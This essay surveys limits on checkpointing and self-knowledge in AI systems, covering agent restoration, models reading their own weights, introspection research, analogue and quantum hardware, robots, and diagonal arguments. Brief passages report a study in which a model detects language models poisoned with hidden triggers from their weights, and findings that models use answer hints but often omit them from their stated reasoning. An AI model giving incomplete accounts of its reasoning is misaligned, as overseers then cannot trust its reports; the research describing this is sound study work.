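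*ACRFence* (2026) identifies a further danger. If an operator restores an agent to a moment before it made a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. Payment systems can ignore an exact repeat of a request, but in the paper's experiments, restored agents worded their requests differently, so checks for duplicates did not catch them. DeepSeek avoids this problem in training by logging every command and its result. When an interrupted task resumes, the system supplies the logged results instead of running the commands again.

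When an agent is looking for a solution by trial and error, complete restoration also erases its memory of the failed attempt, much as reversing the measurement erases what Wigner's friend saw. The agent may then repeat its mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore keep a description of each attempt outside the restored state and add it to the agent's context afterwards. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back and retry in this way scored 15 times as much as one that could not.

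### Holding a record and understanding it

Having a file of its own weights doesn't tell a model what they do, and the model can't read them all at once. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) measured about one token for every 1.45 characters of weights printed as text. A weight such as −0.123, with a space after it, therefore takes about five tokens, so a million-token context holds about 200,000 weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to fill its context about 8 million times to read all its weights.

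DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, and its weights, printed as text, would come to about 8 trillion, so a training run could include all of them. But each training step would change the weights that the text describes.

Some models can interpret much smaller networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of four game-playing networks. Over three runs, each model named the right game all 12 times, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. On three new games that the researchers designed, Astra mostly worked out where things were on the board but not how the game worked.

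Astra also looked for language models that someone had tampered with, again using only the weights. It identified a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned after training in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself.

A model that cannot read a whole file may still be able to understand it by writing programs to analyse it. In another of Goworek and colleagues' tests, Astra and Opus 5.5 used such programs to translate a network for the game Breakout into ordinary code. Their versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra had written that network itself, following a simple plan, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Networks that learn from data are much harder to translate.

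A model might instead report on its internal state without reading its weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such a report as introspection only if it is accurate and the model has not just learned to say it. A model that describes itself as a neural network may only be repeating what it learned in training. The paper notes that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate. For example, models can wrongly describe how they do calculations.

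Researchers can check whether a model's report depends on its internal state by altering the state and leaving the text unchanged. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this and found that the alterations affected what models reported. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), nevertheless calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models used hints about the right answer but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

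Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their internal states with numbers. The ratings changed when the researchers altered those states, but the rating question itself also disturbed them. The paper concludes that a rating is not a reliable measure unless someone has shown that it reflects the state before the question.

A checkpoint solves part of this problem. Researchers can save the model, ask one copy the question and let another continue undisturbed. They can also check the answer against the saved activations. But the copy that answers still has to process the question first, so its report may describe a state that the question has already changed.

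## Hardware whose state cannot be fully read out

Checkpoints of digital systems can be exact because the chip keeps pushing each voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1. Analogue chips also use the values in between, and nothing corrects a small change. Quantum processors can hold states that no one can copy, and much of a robot's state is in its joints and surroundings, not its computer's memory. Some gaps in checkpoints of these systems come from physical law, and others are engineering problems.

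### Weights stored as conductances

An analogue AI chip stores each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny device, or how easily current flows through it. Current equals conductance times voltage, so the device multiplies its weight by the voltage applied to it. If two devices with conductances of 10 and 4 microsiemens receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, they pass 1.0 and 0.8 microamps, and a shared wire adds these for a total of 1.8 microamps. A large grid of such devices can multiply whole lists of numbers at once without moving the weights out of memory, which saves energy.

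Memristors are devices whose conductance can be set and then persists. In one common type, phase-change memory, a pulse of current melts part of a crystal, which cools into a glassy region that conducts poorly. A larger glassy region gives a lower conductance. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the conductance then changes by itself, which are drift, a gradual fall, and read noise, a random fluctuation on top of the drift.

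Averaging more readings reduces the error only up to a point. With many kinds of noise, averaging 100 readings makes the error ten times smaller. But the slowest fluctuations in read noise are typically the strongest, and a short series of readings cannot average them out. During a long series, the conductance drifts.

Syed and colleagues, mostly at IBM, tested a new phase-change device in a 10-by-8 grid. They could set it to 18 different conductances with a margin of 2%. When the grid multiplied lists of numbers, its precision was just over 5 bits, or about 32 distinct values. Similar hardware usually reaches 3 to 4 bits. The conductances also drifted unusually little, but by the standard formula a typical device would still lose about 7% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming.

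Other memristors have many more levels. According to *Benchmarking Stochasticity behind Reproducibility*, one design reached 11 bits, or 2,048 levels, between 50 and 4,114 μS. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) models devices with a nominal 16,384 levels. It uses 75,000 measurements of 3,000 devices to estimate the noise, which determines how many of those levels are usable.

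### Errors in a copy on a second chip

Suppose an engineer writes the same list of weights to two memristor chips. *A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator with hardware–software co-optimization for edge computing* measured programming errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 μS, for conductances between 2 and 20 μS. Chips often represent a weight as the difference between two conductances, so that weights can be negative. If the errors are independent, each weight then has a typical error of about 0.7 μS, and the same weight typically differs by 1 μS between the two chips. For weights with a typical size of about 7 μS, a layer's outputs would differ by about 14%.

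The engineer could instead read the weights from the first chip and write those values to the second. This would carry over the first chip's programming errors, so the two would match better, but the readings would be noisy and the second chip would add its own errors.

The readings can also be systematically wrong. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) found that two devices on the same wire passed less current together than the sum of their separate currents. Neighbouring lines interfere with each other, and a larger total current lowers the voltage across each device. A weight measured alone therefore differs slightly from the weight the chip uses in operation. Modelling these effects doubled the precision of their readout.

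Using fewer levels makes copying much more reliable. With ten levels 2 μS apart and the errors above, about 4% of devices would end up closer to the wrong level. With four levels 6 μS apart, this would almost never happen, so each device could store two bits that anyone could copy. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that similarly split a precise number into several low-precision parts. Splitting a weight this way takes more hardware.

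Software can also make up for much of the imprecision. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated an image classifier on memristor chips one day after programming. Errors in the memory and in the circuits that digitise its output reduced the classifier's accuracy from 84.5% to 37.4%. One cause was that a few large weights forced the rest into a small part of the conductance range, where a given error matters more. Karfakis and Gupta mixed the weights mathematically to even out their sizes, then reversed the mixing digitally after each multiplication. This and some further adjustments brought accuracy back to 82.9% without retraining.

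Reading a conductance to any given useful accuracy is therefore an engineering problem, which better devices, calibration and slower readings can reduce. But predicting its next random fluctuation requires information about the device's microstate, and the no-cloning theorem rules out a general method for copying an unknown microstate.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that machines could learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware, including ones nobody has measured. He called this "mortal computation" because the result "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). The learned weights would be of little use on another chip, even one of the same design.

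For example, suppose a network needs a weight of 4, but because of manufacturing differences, chip A delivers 0.8 times the value it is set to and chip B delivers 1.1 times.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 5 (learned) | 5 (copied) |
| Multiplier | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Weight in use | 4 | 5.5 |

Training on chip A finds a setting of 5 without anyone measuring the multiplier. Copying that setting exactly to chip B gives the wrong weight because its multiplier is different. An engineer who knew both multipliers could calculate that chip B needs about 3.6, but a real chip has a huge number of devices with many kinds of quirk.

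Ulmann and colleagues describe equilibrium propagation, a training method suited to such hardware. The circuit first receives an input and settles by itself. It then settles again while a weak signal nudges its output towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squares of the voltages across its own device in the two settled states. The method therefore works without an accurate model of the circuit. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) develops another method of Hinton's for hardware of this kind.

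How much accuracy a network loses when moved to another device depends on how it was trained. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, simulated networks that compute with light. A network trained to compensate for one device's flaws recognised handwritten digits with 92.3% accuracy on that device, but 58.6% on other devices with large flaws. When they instead trained a network towards settings where small changes make little difference, its accuracy on the other devices was 95.2%.

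Even the original chip may not always behave the same way. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a conventionally trained network fell from 80% accuracy to 7%, which is worse than guessing, as the chip's temperature varied between 21 and 23°C. A record of such a chip's settings would have to include its temperature.

A network trained on one physical chip can still work on another. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), an image classifier trained with memristors in the loop lost less than 2% of its accuracy when transferred to another chip. A likely reason is that the programming errors during training were random, so the network learned to tolerate errors in general, whereas with a fixed flaw it would have learned to compensate for that flaw.

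Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. On the first, it is ordinary computation whose details the programmer does not fully know, so copying it is an engineering problem. On the second, it is not bound by some of the constraints on a Turing machine. The evidence favours the first reading, at least as far as results are concerned. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analogue machines would need unlimited precision to compute more than a Turing machine can. Analogue machines whose results have to survive small disturbances can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

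### Transferring behaviour by distillation

Hinton's remedy is to transfer the behaviour instead of the weights. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he suggests that a younger machine could learn to mimic the outputs of an older one, but calls this "a slow and painful process". Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. The older network might rate a picture as 90% likely to show a dog and 9% a wolf, which gives the younger one more information than the label "dog" would.

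Distillation can also prepare a network for unreliable hardware. *Noisy Machines* (2020) combined distillation with random noise during training, and the resulting networks tolerated up to twice as much noise.

Distillation does not produce a checkpoint, however. The younger network may behave differently on untested inputs, and it can match the older one's outputs with different weights. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Distillation also transfers only what a machine has learned, not what it is in the middle of doing.

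### Quantum processors

A quantum processor works with ordinary computers, whose data can be saved as usual. In *Architectural Foundations for Checkpointing and Restoration in Quantum HPC Systems*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a checkpoint that contains the program's parameters, loop counters, measurement results so far, random seeds and calibration data. The checkpoint leaves out the state of the qubits, and the system recovers by rerunning the quantum part.

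This works well for programs that alternate between the two kinds of computer. In many chemistry programs, for example, an ordinary computer chooses some settings, the quantum processor runs a short calculation many times, and the ordinary computer uses the results to choose better settings. If the processor fails in round 201, the system can reload the settings from the end of round 200 and lose only one round. A single long quantum calculation with no measurements along the way would have to start over.

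In that case the program itself is a kind of record, because running it again from the same starting state produces the same intermediate state. An ordinary computer could also calculate this state, but describing 50 qubits would take about 10¹⁵ complex numbers, and each extra qubit doubles that.

Measurements made during a run make it harder to return to the same state. If a program makes 20 measurements with two equally likely results each, a second run has about one chance in a million of repeating all 20. Saving the first run's results does not improve that chance. Some programs avoid the problem by applying a correction after each result, so that every sequence of results leads to the same final state.

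A qubit that arrives from elsewhere in an unknown state has no program that could be rerun to recreate it. Rerunning a program on a real processor restores the intended state, not the one the processor actually reached, because the program does not include the processor's random errors. In both cases, a quantum memory could preserve the state or receive it in a swap, but no device could, even in principle, make a second copy as a backup.

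Engineers can still inspect some qubits during a run. *QMon* (2025) uses a numerical test to find points where a qubit should not be entangled with the others. It measures the qubit there, rebuilds its state and lets the program continue. If the qubit is entangled after all, the measurement disturbs the calculation.

### Robots

A robot's controller is usually an ordinary computer, and saving its memory is easy. But the state of the whole robot also includes the positions of its joints, the wear and temperature of its motors, and whatever it is holding or has already changed.

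Suppose a robot arm has a motor that turns 1.8 degrees per step, and the controller tracks the arm's angle by counting steps. The controller saves its memory when the count is 20, with the arm at 36 degrees. The arm then moves to 90 degrees, which is 50 steps, and the controller crashes. After the memory is restored, the count is 20 but the arm is still at 90 degrees. If the next instruction is to go to 90 degrees, the controller sends 30 more steps, and the arm swings to 144 degrees and may hit something.

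Checks designed for software alone would miss this error. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls a saved software state consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The restored count meets this standard because the mismatch is between the memory and the arm.

A sensor that measures the arm's angle directly would solve the problem, but only for the arm. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot's grip on the cap of a vial slips. Moving the arm back to its earlier position does not move the cap back, and the threads may already be partly disengaged. The paper recommends that the robot first keep the vial supported and then find out what has changed, for example by taking a new picture or gently probing the cap. It also recommends basing checkpoints on physical results that the robot has verified,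 such as the identity of a sample and the quantity transferred.

For robots, recording a state and restoring it are separate problems. Cameras and scales can record, as accurately as the task requires, that a vial contains the wrong reagent, but reloading the controller's memory will not remove the reagent. Some changes, such as a misplaced cap, can be reversed with enough effort. A mixture cannot be returned to its earlier microstate, because nobody could have recorded that microstate.

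### Recording only what affects behaviour

One reply to these difficulties is that a record only needs to include differences that affect what the system does. Digital checkpoints already work this way by leaving out the chips' microstate. IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware* applies a similar idea to analogue chips. Reading individual devices is prone to error, and what matters is whether each layer of a network multiplies correctly, so the researchers tested each layer as a whole.

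The reply is reasonable for systems that tolerate small errors, but average accuracy is a weak test of whether two systems behave alike. Two chips that each classify 83% of pictures correctly could disagree on up to 34% of them.

How much a small error matters also depends on the algorithm. Most language models cannot revise a token after generating it, so a token changed by an error can alter everything after it. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared these models with diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds and finalise tokens later. On a cluster of 16 analogue chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights.

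The reply is harder to defend for chaotic devices. A circuit might store a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step and drop any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the number becomes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. If the recorded value is 0.301, the error doubles each time and exceeds half the full range after nine steps. A record ten times as precise delays this by only three or four steps. No finite precision would let a copy started from the record follow the original indefinitely.

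Noise makes this worse because it adds new errors as the circuit runs. If noise disturbs the number by one part in a million, even a copy that started from exactly the same number would be useless as a prediction after about 20 steps, because by then the circuit's behaviour depends on microscopic differences that no checkpoint can include.

A weaker standard is still possible, under which the copy only has to produce each kind of behaviour with the same probability as the original. This standard would be enough for a language model that used electrical noise to pick its tokens. Its operators could log each choice and replay the past exactly, but they could not reproduce the original's future choices, because the noise has no saved state, unlike the random-number generator in an ordinary checkpoint.

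## Do the physical limits go beyond the diagonal arguments?

Noise in a circuit limits a record for purely physical reasons, but several other limits on self-measurement resemble the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Gödel and Turing. In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that covers many of those arguments, so one way to compare them with the physical limits is to look for the theorem's structure in each limit.

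### Lawvere's theorem

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem in terms of sets and functions. Let T be a set of things and Y a set of possible answers. Suppose each member of T also serves as a description of all the members, and let f(s, t) be the answer about s according to description t. Suppose also that some function α turns every answer into a different one. Then at least one function from T to Y matches none of the descriptions.

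1. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)) for every t.
2. Suppose some description t₀ matched g, so that g(t) = f(t, t₀) for every t.
3. For t = t₀, this gives f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)).
4. α would then leave the answer f(t₀, t₀) unchanged, but α changes every answer.

An answer that α leaves unchanged is a fixed point, so the proof works whenever α has no fixed point.

To get Cantor's theorem, let T be the whole numbers, let f(n, m) be the nth digit of the mth sequence on a list, and let α swap 0 and 1. Then g is the diagonal with each digit swapped, which is not on the list.

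For the halting problem, let f(n, m) be 1 if program m stops on input n, and 0 if it runs for ever. With the same α, g(n) is 1 exactly when program n runs for ever on input n. By the theorem, no program stops on exactly the inputs where g(n) is 1. But if a program could always determine whether other programs stop, we could use it to write one that computes g(n), stops if the result is 1, and loops for ever if it is 0. This new program would stop on exactly those inputs, which contradicts the theorem, so no program can always determine whether other programs stop.

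Cantor's theorem also applies to the three-bit machine. Its eight states have 2⁸ = 256 yes/no properties, such as "a equals b". If each state described one property, at least 248 properties would have no description. But a record of the machine's state only has to distinguish the eight states, which takes only eight descriptions. The theorem therefore does not by itself rule out a complete self-record.

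Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference really plays a role in these proofs, since they do not have to follow the diagonal. For example, four sequences might begin 0010, 1101, 0110 and 1000. Flipping the first digit of the second sequence, the second digit of the first, the third digit of the fourth and the fourth digit of the third gives 0111, which also differs from all four.

Self-reference alone is not enough for a paradox either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "This sentence is true", which refers to itself but leads to no contradiction. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction because it also denies its own truth.

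### Limits that reverse an answer

Wolpert's first theorem relies on a reversal of this kind. A device can't correctly answer "Is your answer no?" because a correct answer would have to be the opposite of itself. This is the case of Lawvere's theorem where T has a single member, so there is no list and no real diagonal.

Wolpert says that his proofs extend the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars. He also says that inference devices have no capacity for self-reference. Both statements are true because the self-reference is in the question. For example, the exclusive-or machine contains three bits and no description of itself. If someone asks whether c is 0 and reads the answer from c, the answer is wrong, even if nobody notices that the question is about the machine's own answer.

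Wolpert's result applies to anything that gives a yes/no answer, whereas Gödel's and Turing's apply only to systems rich enough for the self-reference their proofs use. Gödel's sentence refers to itself through a code that assigns a number to every sentence, and in Turing's proof a machine has to process its own description.

Aerts's proof fits Lawvere's theorem more closely. T is the set of the observer's states, and f(s, m) is the outcome when an observer in state m examines state s, which can be its own. The reversal swaps the test's "yes" and "no" outcomes. A mathematician can flip the digits of any sequence, but Aerts requires the observer to have a state that runs the reversed test.

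Aerts concludes that if a theory describes observation along with everything else, some outcomes must be uncertain however much anyone knows. The proof does not establish this, because every outcome in the three-bit machine follows from its state and rules, even though the machine cannot answer every question about itself.

### Limits without a reversal

Breuer's proof requires only that two states of the whole system have the same restriction, because no rule for interpreting that restriction can then distinguish them.

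In the world of the number x and the pointer, the limit arises because x can change while the pointer stays where it is. A diagonal argument relies instead on an operation that has no fixed point. Here, for a given x, the operation takes each pointer position to the label for the state the world is then in. For every x it has a fixed point, the position that correctly labels its own state, so the limit cannot come from the lack of one.

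Landauer's principle also starts from two states, 0 and 1, that a reset turns into a single state. Logic does not involve temperature, so deriving the minimum heat released requires thermodynamics as well.

The no-cloning theorem follows from the linearity of quantum theory, because a linear copying step entangles a superposition instead of duplicating it. The epistemic horizon in Gonda and colleagues' toy world comes from the bracket rule for classical interactions.

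The physical limits are independent of the diagonal ones. In the exclusive-or machine, b and c together determine the complete state, so Breuer's limit does not apply, but c still cannot hold the correct answer to "Is c 0?". In a classical world, no law would prevent copying unknown states, but Cantor's and Wolpert's theorems would still hold.

### Comparing the limits

The table includes the halting problem for comparison.

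| Limit | Does it hold for finite systems? | Does it bind an outside helper? | Does it survive small errors or randomness? | Which time does it concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | No | Yes, if the helper is an ordinary computer | Yes, if answers must be reliable for every program | Future |
| Wolpert's first theorem | Yes | No | Yes, for questions about the device's own answer | Any |
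| Wolpert's second theorem | Yes | No, a third device may infer both | Only for some probabilities | Any |
| Aerts's theorem | Yes | No | No | Present |
| Breuer's theorem | Yes | No | Partly | Present, and sometimes past |
| Toy-world horizon | Yes | Yes, if its ready state is only half fixed | Partly | Past and future together |
| No-cloning theorem | Yes | Yes | Partly, since imperfect copies are possible | Present |
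| Landauer's principle | Yes | Yes | Yes, on average | Clearing of past records |

The halting problem does not apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory, because such a computer either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A larger machine can find out which by watching it. The three-bit machine must stop or repeat within eight steps. But for a computer with 80 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has about 190 billion digits, so watching is useless as a general method.

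Randomness affects Wolpert's two theorems very differently. A device is always right about "Is your answer yes?", which scores 1, and always wrong about "Is your answer no?", which scores −1. These scores average to 0, so the device's accuracy about its own answer is 0 whatever the probabilities. But two separate devices can sometimes infer each other almost perfectly.

Breuer's limit depends more on the circumstances. An observer who reads b and c can guess the three-bit machine's complete state correctly half the time if all eight states are equally likely, and more often if the unread bit is correlated with those two.

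An outside helper avoids several of the limits, but only by keeping its record outside the system. The no-cloning theorem and Landauer's principle still apply to the helper.

### The case for a common origin

Yanofsky sums up the diagonal proofs by writing that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties", as a system does when it measures itself. In a passage that Svozil quotes, Gödel traced incompleteness to the fact that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Breuer's point that a part cannot fully describe the whole is similar.

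Turing's result also appears directly in physics, because physical systems can carry out computations. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) describes two examples. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no general method can decide whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one. Jens Eisert and colleagues proved the same about whether a certain outcome can ever occur in a sequence of quantum measurements. These proofs involve materials of unlimited size and sequences of unlimited length. They translate known undecidable problems into physics, so they apply Turing's limit to more problems without adding a different limit.

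The case that the physical limits and the diagonal arguments have a common origin is strongest for Wolpert's and Aerts's theorems, whose proofs reverse an answer, as diagonal arguments do. For the other limits, the case rests on a shared theme. Breuer's theorem, the no-cloning theorem and Landauer's principle all need premises about physical systems that are not part of Lawvere's theorem, and they rule out things that Lawvere's theorem allows.

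### Szangolies's attempt to derive quantum theory

Szangolies goes in the other direction and tries to use Lawvere's theorem to explain features of quantum theory. The physicist John Wheeler suggested a link between quantum theory and undecidable propositions in the 1970s, and said that Gödel threw him out of his office for raising it.

Several attempts to rebuild quantum theory from simple principles assume both that there is a maximum amount of information anyone can have about a system and that it is always possible to learn something new about it. These assumptions are compatible if new information makes old information obsolete. Szangolies wants to derive both from a diagonal argument.

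Szangolies (2020), in *Epistemic Horizons*, gives a simple version:

1. List a system's possible states, s₁, s₂ and so on, and all the yes/no measurements on it, m₁, m₂ and so on.
2. Suppose a single function predicts the result of every measurement on every state.
3. Define a new measurement, m_g, whose result on each state sₖ is the opposite of mₖ's result on that state.
4. If m_g is on the list, at position g, its result on the state s_g has to be the opposite of itself. The function therefore cannot predict it.

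Szangolies interprets this as a superposition, because the system in state s_g neither has nor lacks the property that m_g tests. A measurement of m_g must still give some result, but no result is consistent with s_g, so the system must have left that state. Szangolies compares this change to the collapse of a quantum state.

Szangolies argues that the uncertainty principle comes from a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, which implies that a program can work out only finitely many digits of a random sequence. Locating a system's state with unlimited precision would, on this argument, require infinitely many such digits, so there would be a smallest region to which anyone could narrow down the state.

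The 2020 paper extends the argument to entangled particles. If two measurements on each of two particles all had definite results in advance, there would be 16 possible combinations, and a certain sum of correlations would have to lie between −2 and 2. Quantum theory violates this Bell inequality, as expected if no function gives all the results. Szangolies answers the Frauchiger–Renner argument in the same way, saying that its chain of reasoning combines more information than any one observer can have.

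### From measurement to computation

The derivation depends on treating measurement as a kind of computation. Szangolies compares three processes: a program turns an input into an output, a proof turns axioms into a theorem, and the laws of physics turn an initial state into a later one. He then assumes that every measurement has a program that produces its results. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so this assumption also lets him list all the measurements.

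Dropping the assumption that the list is complete avoids the contradiction in step 4. Szangolies defines a measurement as a test of whether the system's state belongs to a certain set of states. Every state either belongs to the set or does not, so m_g has a definite result for every state, including s_g. The argument shows only that m_g was missing from the list.

A coin, Szangolies's example of a simple system, has two states, heads and tails. Suppose the list contains the measurements "Is it heads?" and "Is it tails?". Reversing the diagonal gives a measurement whose result is "no" in both states. This measurement is not on the list, but anyone can predict its result. Likewise, every measurement on a larger system could have a program that predicts its result, even if no single program predicted them all.

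The diagonal argument also explains little about small systems. A table with eight columns, one for each state, can list all 256 yes/no properties of the three-bit machine, so no property is missing. Yet even a single qubit shows quantum uncertainty. In his discussion of entanglement, Szangolies assumes that each particle has only one definite property and does not derive this number from the diagonal argument.

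Bohm's pilot-wave theory raises another difficulty, because it reproduces the predictions of quantum theory with particles that always have definite positions. Szangolies replies that the theory's results depend on random starting positions, which no program could generate. This reply defends the claim that no program can predict every measurement, but gives up the claim that some properties have no definite value.

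Szangolies acknowledges that he has not derived the whole of quantum theory. His argument does not give a value for Planck's constant, for instance, or explain why the sum of correlations can reach about 2.83 in quantum theory but not 4, the arithmetic maximum.

He identifies two reasons why the diagonal argument fails for quantum states themselves. First, the proof uses t both as a description and as the thing described, which amounts to copying it, and the no-cloning theorem forbids copying unknown quantum states. Second, the quantum operation that swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩ has a fixed point, because it leaves (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 unchanged.

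This fixed point does not help a device answer questions about itself. The state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 in a sense meets the requirement that a machine's bit c finish as the opposite of itself, but anyone who reads c gets either 0 or 1, and both are wrong. Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either, since an ordinary computer can simulate them, though often very slowly.

### Self-reference that succeeds

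Lawvere's theorem also has a positive form. If the descriptions cover the function g that the proof constructs, α has a fixed point. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem is an example. For any computable method of rewriting programs, there is a program that behaves the same before and after the rewriting. This is why a program can print its own complete text.

Kleene's theorem also leads to new limits. Suppose a program could always tell whether other programs ever output the number 7. Someone could use it to replace every program that outputs 7 with one that doesn't, and vice versa. By Kleene's theorem, some program would behave the same way as its replacement, which is impossible because only one of the two outputs 7. Rice's theorem generalises this result. No program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless all of them have it or none do.

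In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to argue that a universe could simulate itself. He assumes that a computer with enough information about a universe's current state could calculate the future value of anything measurable in it. He also assumes that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with memory that can grow without limit. If both assumptions hold, the computer can simulate the whole universe, including itself and the simulation it is running.

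The computer doesn't need room for an endless series of simulations inside simulations, because Kleene's theorem allows a program to use its own text and the simulation runs more slowly than the universe. If each simulated second takes ten seconds, then after 100 seconds the simulation has reached its tenth second, and the simulation inside it has reached its first. The simulation falls further behind the longer it runs.

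This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, because the simulation does not show the universe's present state. The computer also needs data about the simulation's starting state. Under Kleene's theorem, the program can obtain its own text, but someone would still have to measure everything else, and an embedded observer might not be able to.

Wolpert studies what is mathematically possible and does not claim our universe could contain such a computer. His main analysis covers deterministic, classical computation. He argues that the people in a self-simulation and the people running it would be equally real, so it would make no sense to ask which were the originals. He also uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about such simulations are undecidable.

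### Which limits apply to which AI systems

For a digital AI, the logical limits matter more than the quantum and thermodynamic ones, which do not prevent checkpoints. Wolpert's first theorem applies however good the model is, so the model's yes/no reply to "Will you answer no?" will be wrong.

Breuer's theorem limits what a digital AI can record about its whole memory in part of that memory, but it does not limit a checkpoint stored elsewhere. The halting problem does not strictly apply to an AI with fixed memory, but predicting what such an AI will eventually do may still take as long as running it.

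The same logical limits apply to an AI that depends on its particular hardware, such as an analogue chip. The no-cloning theorem also matters if microscopic noise affects the AI's behaviour, but most of the difficulty in copying such an AI is practical.

A quantum AI faces the same logical limits, and the no-cloning theorem also prevents anyone from copying unknown quantum states in its memory. The AI can still copy ordinary data stored as 0s and 1s.
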